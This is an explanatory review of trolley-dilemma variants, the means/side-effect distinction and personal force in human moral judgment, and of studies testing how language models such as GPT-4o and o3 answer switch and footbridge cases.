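# Harm as a means, harm as a side effect, and personal force in language models' answers to trolley dilemmas

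## What do the trolley variants vary?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several others. It comes as a set of short stories in which the stakes stay the same, usually one death against five, but the way the one person dies changes. Most people approve of the killing in some stories and reject it in others. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about which principle, if any, justifies the difference, and psychologists have used the stories to study which details affect people's judgments. More recently, researchers have given the same stories to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to see whether the models' answers follow the same pattern as people's.

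Much of the debate concerns whether the rescue plan needs the harm to the victim and whether the killer pushes the victim by hand. The two most famous stories differ in both respects, so we can't tell which detail is responsible when people answer them differently. Several of the less famous variants make it possible to test each detail separately.

### The cases

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared a tram driver with a judge. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another, and will kill either five men on one track or one man on the other. The judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot expected readers to agree at once that the driver should steer toward the one man, but to be appalled at the idea of the judge framing someone. She argued that the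 driver has to injure somebody and should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Lillehammer, in the edited volume *The Trolley Problem*, traces the footbridge story to the same paper. Most later work follows the versions in Thomson's 1985 article, also titled *The Trolley Problem*.

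In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson had a reason for replacing Foot's driver with a bystander: a driver who does nothing runs five people over, while a bystander who does nothing only fails to save them. She thought that the bystander may turn the trolley all the same, which is awkward for Foot's explanation. (By 2008 she had changed her mind and argued that turning it would be wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*.)

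In the footbridge case, the trolley is about to pass under a bridge on its way toward five people. A very heavy man is leaning over the railing, and a shove would send him onto the track. His body would stop the trolley, but he would die. Everyone Thomson had asked about this case told her that the shove would be impermissible.

Thomson's loop case adds a stretch of rail to the switch case, so that the side track loops back to the five. The one man on the side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five anyway.

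The remaining two cases, in the form used here, come from the psychology paper *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009). The man-in-front case, adapted from earlier psychological work, is a variant of the loop with a heavy weight on the side track, just behind the man. The trolley still kills him, but the weight is what stops the trolley. The remote footbridge case keeps the bridge but replaces the push with a distant switch, which opens a trapdoor and drops the victim onto the track. Thomson had already imagined a similar case, in which the agent wobbles a low handrail until the man leaning on it topples over, and she judged it no better than shoving him.

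### Means and side effects

Harm is a means when the plan needs it to reach its goal, and a side effect when the agent foresees it but the plan would succeed without it. The doctrine of double effect is the moral principle based on this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense. Under the doctrine, an agent may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. A standard illustration contrasts two pilots whose bombs can kill the same number of people. One bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, and the other bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale.

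The doctrine does not excuse every side effect. Its traditional form has four conditions: the act must be acceptable in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one. Foot gave the example of merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous. The merchants are murderers even though the deaths are not part of their plan.

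To distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, Thomson suggested imagining that the one person had vanished just before the agent acted, and asking whether the agent could still have saved the five. In the switch case the agent could, because the trolley would roll down an empty side track. The same is true in the man-in-front case, because the weight stops the trolley whether or not anyone is standing in front of it. But in the footbridge case there would be nobody to push, in the remote footbridge case the trapdoor would open under nobody, and in the loop case the trolley would come round and hit the five. The harm is therefore a side effect in the switch and man-in-front cases, and a means in the other three, where the plan depends on the victim.

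Thomson rejected this test as a solution to the puzzle because of the loop case. She could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, so she held that the agent may turn the trolley in the loop case too, despite needing the man's body. If she is right, needing the victim cannot by itself make the footbridge push wrong. She appealed instead to rights, arguing that a shove infringes a man's rights even if he comes to no harm, while turning a trolley onto a track infringes nobody's. Other philosophers dispute her reading of the loop. Lillehammer reports an argument by Liezl van Zyl that someone who diverts the trolley need not view the workman as a means, even though the rescue causally requires his death. The loop case is useful to experimenters whichever side is right, because it combines the victim's role in the footbridge case with the agent's use of a lever in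 the switch case.

### Personal force

The footbridge agent also uses his own muscles to push the victim. Greene and colleagues coined the term "personal force" for this. An agent applies personal force to someone when the force that directly acts on that person comes from the agent's muscles, as in pushing with the hands or with a rigid object. Firing a gun or flipping a switch to open a trapdoor also takes some muscular effort, but neither applies personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet and gravity makes the victim fall.

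Personal force is easily confused with touching the victim or standing near him, since an ordinary push involves all three. Greene and colleagues separated them with four versions of the footbridge story. In the standard version, the agent pushes the victim with his hands. In the second, he pushes with a pole, which removes the contact but keeps the force and closeness. In the third, he stands beside the victim and opens a trapdoor with a switch, which leaves only closeness. In the fourth, he uses the switch from a distance, which removes closeness too. Comparing the pole version with the nearby switch therefore isolates personal force. The standard and remote versions differ in force, contact and distance, so a researcher who compares only those two has to argue separately that contact and distance do not matter.

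The definition has loose edges. Greene and colleagues left open whether throwing someone counts in the same way as pushing, and whether pulling does.

### Two factors, four combinations

Both factors can be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The cases so far cover three. Greene and colleagues wrote the "obstacle collide" case for the fourth, in which the harm is a side effect but involves personal force. The agent, Joe, must run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch that will divert the trolley. A man is standing in the way, and Joe runs into him and knocks him off the bridge to his death. Joe applies the force with his own body, but the rescue does not depend on hitting the man.

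| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | Switch; man-in-front | Obstacle collide |
| **Harm as a means** | Loop; remote footbridge | Footbridge, by hand or with a pole |

The footbridge case differs from the switch case in two ways, because the victim is used as a means and is also pushed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of answers approve of turning the trolley and 30 percent approve of the push. The 60-point gap could come almost entirely from the victim's role as a means, almost entirely from the push, or from the two in combination. The loop case helps distinguish these possibilities because the victim is a means but nobody is pushed. If 85 percent approve in the loop case, approval falls 5 points when the victim becomes a means and another 55 when the push is added. If only 35 percent approve, it falls 55 points at the first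 step and 5 at the second.

In general terms, write S for side-effect cases and M for means cases, with 0 for no force and 1 for force, and let each symbol stand for the approval rate in that corner. Then:

S0 − M1 = (S0 − M0) + (M0 − M1)

The same gap also splits along the other route, through the upper right corner:

S0 − M1 = (S0 − S1) + (S1 − M1)

The two routes assign the same share to each factor only if force lowers approval equally in means cases and in side-effect cases. The difference between those two drops, (M0 − M1) − (S0 − S1), is the interaction. When it is large, the share of the gap due to force depends on the route, since force may matter only where the victim is a means. Measuring the interaction requires all four combinations of harm type and force, including the rarely used obstacle collide case.

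The loop and remote footbridge cases both involve harm as a means without personal force, but they differ in other ways. In the loop case, the man is already on the track and the agent redirects the trolley toward him. In the remote footbridge case, the agent drops a man who was safe on a bridge into the trolley's path, and Greene and colleagues speculated that the drop may register as an additional intentional harm. The remote footbridge case therefore differs from the switch case in more than the victim's role. A minimal pair, two versions of a story that differ only in one morally relevant feature, avoids this problem. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) designed their moral dilemmas this way. The loop and man-in-front cases come close to a minimal pair for means against side effect, as do the pole and nearby switch cases for personal force.

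### How finely to describe an intention

The lower row of the table assumes that the man's death in the footbridge case is a means of stopping the trolley. Philosophers have attacked this assumption because the agent needs a heavy body in front of the trolley but arguably doesn't need the man to die.

Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, explains the difficulty using a definition adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, under which an agent intends the expected consequences of an act that explain why he does it and merely foresees the rest. The agent on the footbridge pushes the man so that he will land on the track and stop the trolley. The man's injuries do not explain the push, because the agent would be glad if he were unhurt. On this definition the man's death is a side effect, just like the death on the side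 track, and the doctrine of double effect no longer separates the two cases.

Foot raised this problem in 1967. She described explorers who are trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth, and who have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they wanted only to blast him out of the way and merely foresaw that he would die. Foot thought this argument ridiculous, but she conceded that defenders of the doctrine would struggle to say when a harm is too close to the agent's aim to count as separate from it.

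Fitzpatrick distinguishes three replies. Some philosophers try to supply the missing standard of closeness. Others accept a strict notion of intention and try to show that the doctrine still condemns the push. Warren Quinn replaced the contrast between intending and foreseeing harm with the question of whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to benefit from that involvement. The footbridge agent does this even if he hopes the man survives, but the bystander at the switch does not. Fitzpatrick finds a version of Quinn's account the most plausible description of how people judge.

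Thomson's vanishing test fits well with Quinn's approach, since it tests whether the plan needs the victim to be present, whether or not it needs him to die. In trolley experiments, "harm as a means" is best read in the same way: the plan needs the trolley to hit the victim, or needs something equally harmful to happen to him. Some cases are still hard to classify. In a companion to the obstacle collide case, Joe has to deliberately shove the man off the bridge to clear his path to the switch. Greene and colleagues classed this obstacle push case as harm as a means, because the shove is a necessary step. Yet the man is only in the way, and Joe would reach the switch more easily if he vanished. Greene and colleagues acknowledged the difference between removing an obstacle and using a victim. It matters for their results because this case represented the combination of means and personal force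 in their main four-way comparison.

Asking people what the agent intended is not enough to settle whether a harm is a means or a side effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they disapprove of it, so their description of the act may already reflect their moral judgment of it. It is safer to classify the harm from the structure of the story before anyone answers.

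### How researchers question a model

A language model receives the case as written text, followed by a question. Some researchers reuse the philosophers' words. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for giving psychological tests to models, contains Thomson's description of the trolley driver almost verbatim, including the remark that "Mrs. Foot has arranged" for a workman to be on the side track, and offers the answers Yes and No. One drawback is that the passage concerns a driver, not a bystander. Another is that a model's training data probably includes the passage, along with many discussions of it. A newly written story reduces the second problem.

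The answer can take several forms. A forced choice between two options is easy to count. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, labels pushing A and not pushing B, and also asks for a justification. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a rating from 1, "completely unacceptable", to 7, "completely acceptable", which can show a difference between two acts that a model would reject in a yes-or-no question. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) records the model's verdict, confidence score and reasons. If the model answers freely, a person or program must then classify its text as approval or disapproval.

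Researchers usually need more than one answer to each prompt, because a model chooses its words partly at random. They control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) used a temperature above zero, because at zero a model nearly always gives the same answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) collected 100 answers for each combination of model, dilemma and wording. With that many answers, the approval rate, which is the share in favor of the sacrifice, has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. That margin covers only the randomness of one model's replies to one prompt, so it doesn't mean what it would in a survey of 100 people.

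The wording of a question can affect the answer more than randomness does. "Should I pull the lever?" is a request for advice and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" is a request for a judgment, so a respondent can consistently think the act permissible without recommending it. To average over such effects in their own dilemmas, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put each scenario in three question forms and two answer orders, ten times each. They start a fresh session for every scenario so that the others cannot influence the reply.

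Studies also need a rule for counting refusals. Himmelreich counts them separately from Yes, No and unclear answers, whereas *CORDA* counts a refusal as choosing the default outcome, which in its footbridge case means leaving the five to die. Suppose a model gives 40 approvals, 20 rejections and 40 refusals. It approves in 40 percent of all answers but 67 percent of the clear ones, and *CORDA*'s rule counts 60 of the 100 answers as decisions not to push.

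Even the date can affect a model's answers. Himmelreich asked one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same switch question on two dates nine days apart, and the share of Yes answers fell from 30 to 14 percent. A comparison between two trolley cases is therefore most informative when the researcher tests both on the same version of the model in the same period, with the same question and the same rule for refusals.

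## How strongly do people draw the two distinctions?

People judge the switch case and the footbridge case very differently. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected judgments from about 5,000 visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. Among visitors who saw the switch case first, 89 percent said it was permissible to turn the train, while 11 percent of those who saw the footbridge case first said it was permissible to shove the man. The gap was wide in every demographic group large enough to test, including people with and without training in moral philosophy.

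The two cases differ in both factors, so psychologists have needed other comparisons to estimate how much of this 78-point gap each factor explains. They have disagreed about the answer.

### Pushing, touching and standing close

Greene and colleagues tested the four footbridge versions described above on people recruited in public places in New York and Boston. Each person read one version and rated the act on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. Moving the trapdoor switch away from the victim did not detectably change the ratings, and neither did having the agent push with a pole instead of by hand. But people rated pushing with the pole clearly less acceptable than using the nearby switch, and this comparison isolates personal force.

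This effect was d = 0.40, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The groups contained between 72 and 160 people, too few to rule out small effects of contact or distance. Greene and colleagues therefore checked the contact result with a different story, in which an agent in a speedboat can save five drowning swimmers only by lightening the boat by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. Each of 91 people rated one of three versions on a scale where 1 meant "forbidden", 4 "permissible" and 7 "obligatory". The average was 2.28 when the agent pushed the passenger by hand, 2.33 when he pushed with an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger tumbled off the back. Contact again made almost no difference, while force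 lowered the rating by about a point (d = 0.69).

Greene and colleagues asked their participants how likely the plan was to work in real life, to test whether people reject the footbridge push because they doubt that a body would stop a trolley. Participants who expected a worse outcome than the story described rated the acts lower, but the effect of force remained after a statistical adjustment for these expectations.

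The finding changed the interpretation of earlier data. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked 332 people to rate pairs of stories that differed in physical contact. People rated the contact version significantly lower in five of the six pairs, and effect sizes ranged from 0.07 to 0.62 across all six pairs. An agent who touches a victim in these stories usually also pushes him, so Greene and colleagues argued that the apparent effect of contact was really an effect of force.

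### The two factors together

In all four footbridge versions the victim is a means. To find out whether force also matters when the harm is a side effect, Greene and colleagues ran a second experiment with 366 people, each of whom rated one of four cases: loop, man-in-front, obstacle collide or obstacle push. (In the two obstacle cases, Joe knocks a man off a footbridge on his way to the switch, either by running into him or by deliberately shoving him aside.)

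People rated the obstacle push case significantly less acceptable than each of the other cases, which did not differ detectably from one another. They rated running into the man and killing him about as acceptable as killing him with a diverted trolley. When nobody applied force, they rated using the victim to stop the trolley about as acceptable as killing him as a side effect. The interaction between the two factors was statistically significant (p = .006).

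At face value, this result means that neither factor has an effect alone, but the ratings from the two experiments seem to complicate that reading. The obstacle push case scored about 5 out of 9, as did the earlier experiment's two trapdoor versions of the footbridge story, in which nobody pushes anyone. Greene and colleagues suggest that the extra harm of the drop may lower the trapdoor ratings, while the obstacle push may score higher because it does not use the victim. Whatever the explanation, the result for harm as a means without force depends on whether the loop case or a trapdoor case represents it.

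A broader set of stories avoids relying on one case for each combination. Greene and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings from Cushman and colleagues, sorting 19 stories about harmful actions into the four combinations. The averages, on the scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| **Harm as a means** | 3.58 | 2.92 |

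Without personal force, means stories scored 4.25 − 3.58 = 0.67 points lower than side-effect stories. With force, they scored 4.53 − 2.92 = 1.61 points lower. The interaction is the difference between those two gaps, 1.61 − 0.67 = 0.94. It can also be calculated from the effects of force, which lowered the ratings of means stories by 0.66 and raised those of side-effect stories by 0.28, a difference of 0.66 + 0.28 = 0.94.

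Because the interaction is so large, each factor's share of the gap depends heavily on which factor is changed first. The gap between the top left and bottom right cells is 4.25 − 2.92 = 1.33 points. If the victim first becomes a means and the push is added second, the victim's role accounts for 0.67 points and the push for 0.66. If the push is added first, it accounts for −0.28 points and the victim's role for 1.61.

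The reanalysis found a significant means effect even without force (p = .02), which the four-case experiment did not, but the effect was weaker than with force. The rise of 0.28 for force in side-effect stories was not significant. Greene and colleagues treated each story as one data point so that the result would not depend on the quirks of a few plots, but this left only three data points that combined means and force. The interaction between means and force was narrowly significant (p = .04).

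Three of the stories from Cushman and colleagues are unusually easy to compare because a man falls from a footbridge in each. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts a boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man into its new path. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar to slow it down. Frank pushes the man instead of using a lever. People rated Dennis 0.50 points above Evan, and Evan 1.07 above Frank. Across these three stories, about a third of the total difference comes from using the victim and two-thirds from the push. The fall can't explain the gap between Dennis and Evan, since it happens in both stories.

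### Using the victim without pushing him

The size of the means effect without personal force is the most disputed figure in this literature. Hauser and colleagues found that 56 percent of people approved of throwing the switch in their version of the loop case, compared with 72 percent in the man-in-front case. Because the agent throws a switch in both cases, the 16-point difference seems to depend only on whether the harm to the victim is a means or a side effect.

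In the same data, however, approval was 89 percent in the switch case and 72 percent in the man-in-front case, though both involve a side effect and no force. Differences in how the stories were told evidently moved answers as much as the means distinction did. The means contrast also nearly disappeared when the same person judged both the loop and man-in-front cases in one session. Only 5.8 percent of these people gave different verdicts, probably because the stories looked so alike.

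To get around this, Hauser and colleagues wrote again to people who had seen only one of the two cases and had answered it as the doctrine of double effect predicts. After an average of 20 weeks, 207 of them judged the other case. Across their two answers, 33 percent approved of acting in the man-in-front case but not in the loop case. Some of these people may have answered inconsistently after five months.

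Later researchers often failed to find the gap. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) lists a study by Zimmerman in which 89 percent approved in both cases and an unpublished study by May in which 77 percent did. An earlier study by the legal scholar John Mikhail found 48 percent approval for the loop case and 62 percent for man-in-front.

Waldmann and Dieterich, who found no significant difference in 2007, blamed the wording of the earlier experiments, and Greene and colleagues agreed. In the man-in-front text, a man stands in front of a heavy object. In the loop text, readers first learn that there is a heavy object on the side track and then that "the heavy object is a man". Describing a person as an object could make the act seem worse regardless of the causal structure. This explanation is plausible, and the difference in wording means that the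 original texts were not a minimal pair. But the later studies differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so their results do not prove that the phrase caused the gap.

The failures to find an effect also don't prove that the true effect is zero, because the confidence intervals include small effects. Feltz and May calculated an effect of −0.02 for the comparison in Greene and colleagues (95 percent confidence interval −0.30 to 0.26) and 0.11 for the one in Waldmann and Dieterich (−0.33 to 0.54).

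*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result outside the trolley literature. It repeated an older experiment in which a zookeeper must stop a parasite that threatens 200 species. He can poison the animals that host the parasite, or poison the parasite itself, knowing that this will also kill those animals. Five species die out either way. People tended to judge it worse to target the animals, with an effect of 0.41 among 46 students in Hong Kong and 0.36 among 314 Americans. Participants compared the two options side by side, which made the distinction hard to miss, so the method may exaggerate how much it matters in everyday judgments.

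### The pooled evidence

Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, that compared judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect. They recorded whether the means story involved personal contact, such as pushing or bumping, that the side-effect story lacked. They chose contact as a broad, intuitive category, and acknowledged that it usually involves personal force.

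Since studies measured judgments in different ways, Feltz and May ran three separate analyses. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Type of study | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Same people rate both stories (standardized change) | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Different people rate each story (standardized difference) | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.20) | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.80) |
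| Yes-or-no answers (log odds ratio) | about 1.97, printed as 2.97 (1.50 to 2.45) | 0.78 (0.13 to 1.44) |

In each analysis, the effect was two to three times as large with contact as without it. Without contact, the effect was small but still statistically distinguishable from zero. Tests found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Results varied greatly between studies, so the averages don't predict the result for any particular pair of stories.

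Feltz and May give a log odds ratio of 2.97 for yes-or-no studies with contact, which must be wrong because it lies outside its own confidence interval. The first digit is evidently a misprint, and the value should be 1.97. The middle of the interval is 1.975, and its width of 0.95 implies a standard error of 0.95 ÷ 3.92 = 0.242, which gives 1.97 when multiplied by the reported z value of 8.14. The same error affects the odds ratio, which is printed as 19.48 but should be about 7.

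An odds ratio compares the odds of approval in the two stories. Suppose 80 percent of people approve of killing as a side effect, which is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by 7, the ratio for killing as a means with contact, gives 36 percent approval. The misprinted ratio would give 17 percent. Without contact, the ratio is 2.18, so 65 percent would approve of killing as a means.

The contact studies mostly compare stories like switch and footbridge, which differ both in personal force and in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Their larger effects therefore do not isolate the means distinction. The extra drop could come from force on its own or from force making the use of the victim seem worse. The obstacle collide result favors the second explanation, because people did not seem to mind the force when the harm was a side effect, but the pooled data are not enough to tell which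 is right.

In *Moral judgment reloaded*, one group (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) tested both kinds of comparison. They standardized 46 dilemmas from earlier literature and found that judgments depended on personal force, intention and interactions among the factors studied. In the pooled analysis, the means effect from their data is 0.60 with contact and 0.15 without.

### Does the means distinction matter in its own right?

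Feltz and May describe three readings of their result, including a skeptical one on which ordinary moral thinking contains no separate rule against using people as means. The psychologist Joshua Greene has suggested that people have something like an alarm that responds to typical acts of violence, and that harm as a means, direct action and personal force set it off together. The small effect without contact would then be a kind of error, and the doctrine of double effect would lose its support from common intuition. Feltz and May doubt this reading because the small effect persists across different measures, and some studies find it even when the agent only damages property or causes a financial loss.

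On a non-skeptical reading, people do care about the means distinction, and contact only helps them notice it. Feltz and May compare this to seeing that an object is red. Opening your eyes greatly affects your judgment, but it isn't a reason to think the object is red. This reading is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption among defenders of double effect that people recognize the distinction easily, with or without a push.

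A moderately skeptical reading falls between these: people respond mainly to the combination. This reading has several variants. People may be judging how violent an act is, or how deeply the agent is involved in producing the harm. The distinction may matter more for some kinds of wrong, such as damage to property, than for killing. It is also possible that only some people draw the distinction. If half the population had an effect of 1 and the other half an effect of 0, the average would be 0.5, close to what the studies report. We therefore can't tell from an average whether everyone has a weak tendency or only some people have a strong one.

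These readings stem from a dispute about the psychological mechanism. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, argue that all humans have a moral faculty for judging actions by their causes and consequences. They model it on Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. Mikhail defends a similar theory, often called moral grammar, in which people unconsciously follow a rule that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect.

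People's explanations fit this theory fairly well. Cushman and colleagues asked participants to explain why they had rated the two stories in a pair differently. Only 32 percent of explanations for the means pairs named a difference that could account for the ratings, compared with 60 percent for the contact pairs and 81 percent for pairs that contrasted an action with an omission. Hauser and colleagues obtained 23 usable explanations from people who had judged the loop and man-in-front cases differently, and only three were adequate.

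A rule that people follow but can't state need not be innate or specific to morality. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, proposed that harm as a means seems worse because people see it as more intentional. Because disapproval can itself make an outcome seem intentional, they added stories with no moral stakes. In one, a driver hurrying to the theater knocks a rock, rather than a climber, off a cliff road. They concluded that the means distinction affects judgments of intention even in these stories, and that it influences moral judgment mainly through judgments of intention.

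Greene and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, called the action-planning account. The brain has a system for planning how to move objects with the body's own force. Part of moral judgment may monitor these plans and reject any that aims to cause harm by direct force. This would explain why the two factors work together, and why people object so little to running into the man on the footbridge, since harming him is not part of the plan.

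Neither theory fits all the results in its simplest form. If the unconscious rule concerned only means and side effects, pushing should make no difference, yet people rated the pole push below the nearby trapdoor. A defender of moral grammar could count the push as an additional harm, but the trapdoor also drops the man onto the track. The action-planning account predicts no means effect without force, but the reanalysis and the pooled data both show a small one. Greene and colleagues proposed only a subsystem of moral judgment, though, so some other process could produce that effect.

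Ratings also don't show why a push would lower approval. People could be more reluctant to do harm, less inclined to save the greater number, or both. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) distinguishes these two explanations.

### The pattern in other countries

Most of the early participants were American. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used a website, the Moral Machine, to collect answers from 70,000 people in ten languages. Each person saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, with pictures and a short text, and chose what "the man in blue" should do.

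Averaged over countries, 81 percent chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The share fell 9 points from switch to loop and 21 from loop to footbridge, so the push again accounted for about two-thirds of the total fall from switch to footbridge. Awad and colleagues put the difference between switch and loop at about 0.10 on Cohen's h, a scale for comparing percentages. The standard formula gives about 0.21 for 81 and 72 percent, but both values are small.

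Their loop text does not describe the man as a heavy object, so that wording cannot explain the 9-point difference. But the loop case is compared with the ordinary switch case rather than a man-in-front case, so the tracks differ as well as the victim's role.

In the study by Awad and colleagues, 51 percent of people accepted the footbridge push, compared with 11 percent in the study by Hauser and colleagues. Awad and colleagues asked what someone should do instead of what is permissible, and their sample was different. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who answered a survey about themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations are more willing to accept the push.

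Willingness to sacrifice varied considerably between countries and was generally lower in the East than in the West. It was high in the United States and low in China and Japan, so studies that compared only those countries may have exaggerated the regional difference. Among countries with large samples, the gap between switch and loop was fairly uniform, but the gap between loop and footbridge varied more. People in countries where it is easy to form new relationships tended to accept the sacrifice more in all three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy, but the evidence for this is a correlation across countries.

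They also infer from the constant order that basic mental processes, not cultural norms, produce it. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they give no evidence for this inference. Cultures might well share a norm against pushing people to their deaths.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) ran Greene and colleagues' experiments again in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They recruited 27,502 people but excluded 80.6 percent from the main analysis, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas or had failed attention checks. Personal force lowered ratings of the trolley stories in every cluster, with effects of 0.38 in the East, 0.51 in the South and 0.29 in the West. It did so in the speedboat stories too.

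The interaction was less consistent. In the Western cluster, force lowered ratings by 1.23 points more on a nine-point scale when the harm was a means. In the South the difference was 1.00, just short of the threshold for strong evidence that Bago and colleagues had set in advance. In the East it was 0.11 in the opposite direction, which they called inconclusive. They had planned for 1,800 people in each cluster but had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South after exclusions, so the Eastern result is weak evidence either way. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence for the interaction in the trolley stories in all three clusters. In the speedboat stories they found it only in the West, where the interaction was about half as large as in the trolley stories.

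Including people who already knew the trolley problem left the interaction in the trolley stories about the same size in the West and made it larger elsewhere. Knowing the problem therefore does not by itself make people treat the cases alike. This is relevant to language models because their training data almost certainly included the problem.

### What a humanlike model would answer

These results suggest that when both stories use a lever, a model that judges as people do should approve slightly less of harm as a means than of harm as a side effect. This difference ranges from zero to about 16 percentage points in the human studies, so a model that treats the loop and man-in-front cases alike is still within the human range. Adding a push to harm as a means should lower approval much further. The drop was 21 points in the data from Awad and colleagues and 45 in the data from Hauser and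 colleagues. Adding force to a side effect, as in the obstacle collide case, should change approval little.

The overall level of approval is a poor test, because people's acceptance of the footbridge push ranges from 11 to 51 percent in these two studies alone. The relative size of the drops in approval between cases is more informative. If a model's approval falls sharply when the victim is used as a means, even though no one pushes him, its answers depend more on the means distinction than people's do. Force affects a model's answers differently from people's if its approval is as low in the obstacle collide case as in the footbridge case.

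## Do models judge the footbridge case worse than the switch case?

Language models usually approve of turning the trolley more often than of pushing the man, as people do. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Himmelreich put the two cases to four OpenAI models in four wordings, the gap in approval ranged from 8 to 100 percentage points.

Early tests of models' moral judgment did not compare the two cases. In 2021 the research institute AllenAI released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. Its developers reported that it rated "running over one person to save four people" as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, objected that this ranking reveals little about the model's principles, since someone who condemns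 both acts would still think it worse to kill four people than one. They gave Delphi an adapted questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Delphi agreed with every statement about valuing everyone's welfare equally, but with none about harming someone for the greater good. Taken literally, its answers about harm would rule out both pulling the lever and pushing the person, so they don't show whether Delphi would have judged the two cases differently.

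In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several versions of a general question, such as whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Its answers favored the sacrifice in some conversations and opposed it in others. The questions they quote mention neither a lever nor a bridge, but the result was an early sign that a model's answer might depend on how the question is worded.

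### A thousand answers to each case

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They wanted to know whether better reasoning would make a model more utilitarian, because some psychologists link deliberate thinking in people to utilitarian judgments. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests per case. The switch prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only Yes or No and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt named the Footbridge Dilemma and asked "Should I push the person off the bridge?"

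Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the same prompts and the same version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so Himmelreich replaced it with two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and added GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning. The table gives percentages of 1,000 answers. "Neither" combines outright refusals with replies that discuss the dilemma without giving a verdict.

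| Model | Switch: yes | Switch: no | Switch: neither | Footbridge: yes | Footbridge: no | Footbridge: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original study) | 41.5 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| o1-mini (original study) | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 40.1 | 19.4 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o (replication) | 30.3 | 20.7 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 96.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (replication) | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
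| o3-mini (replication) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 88.5 |
| o3 (replication) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 37.1 | 52.7 |

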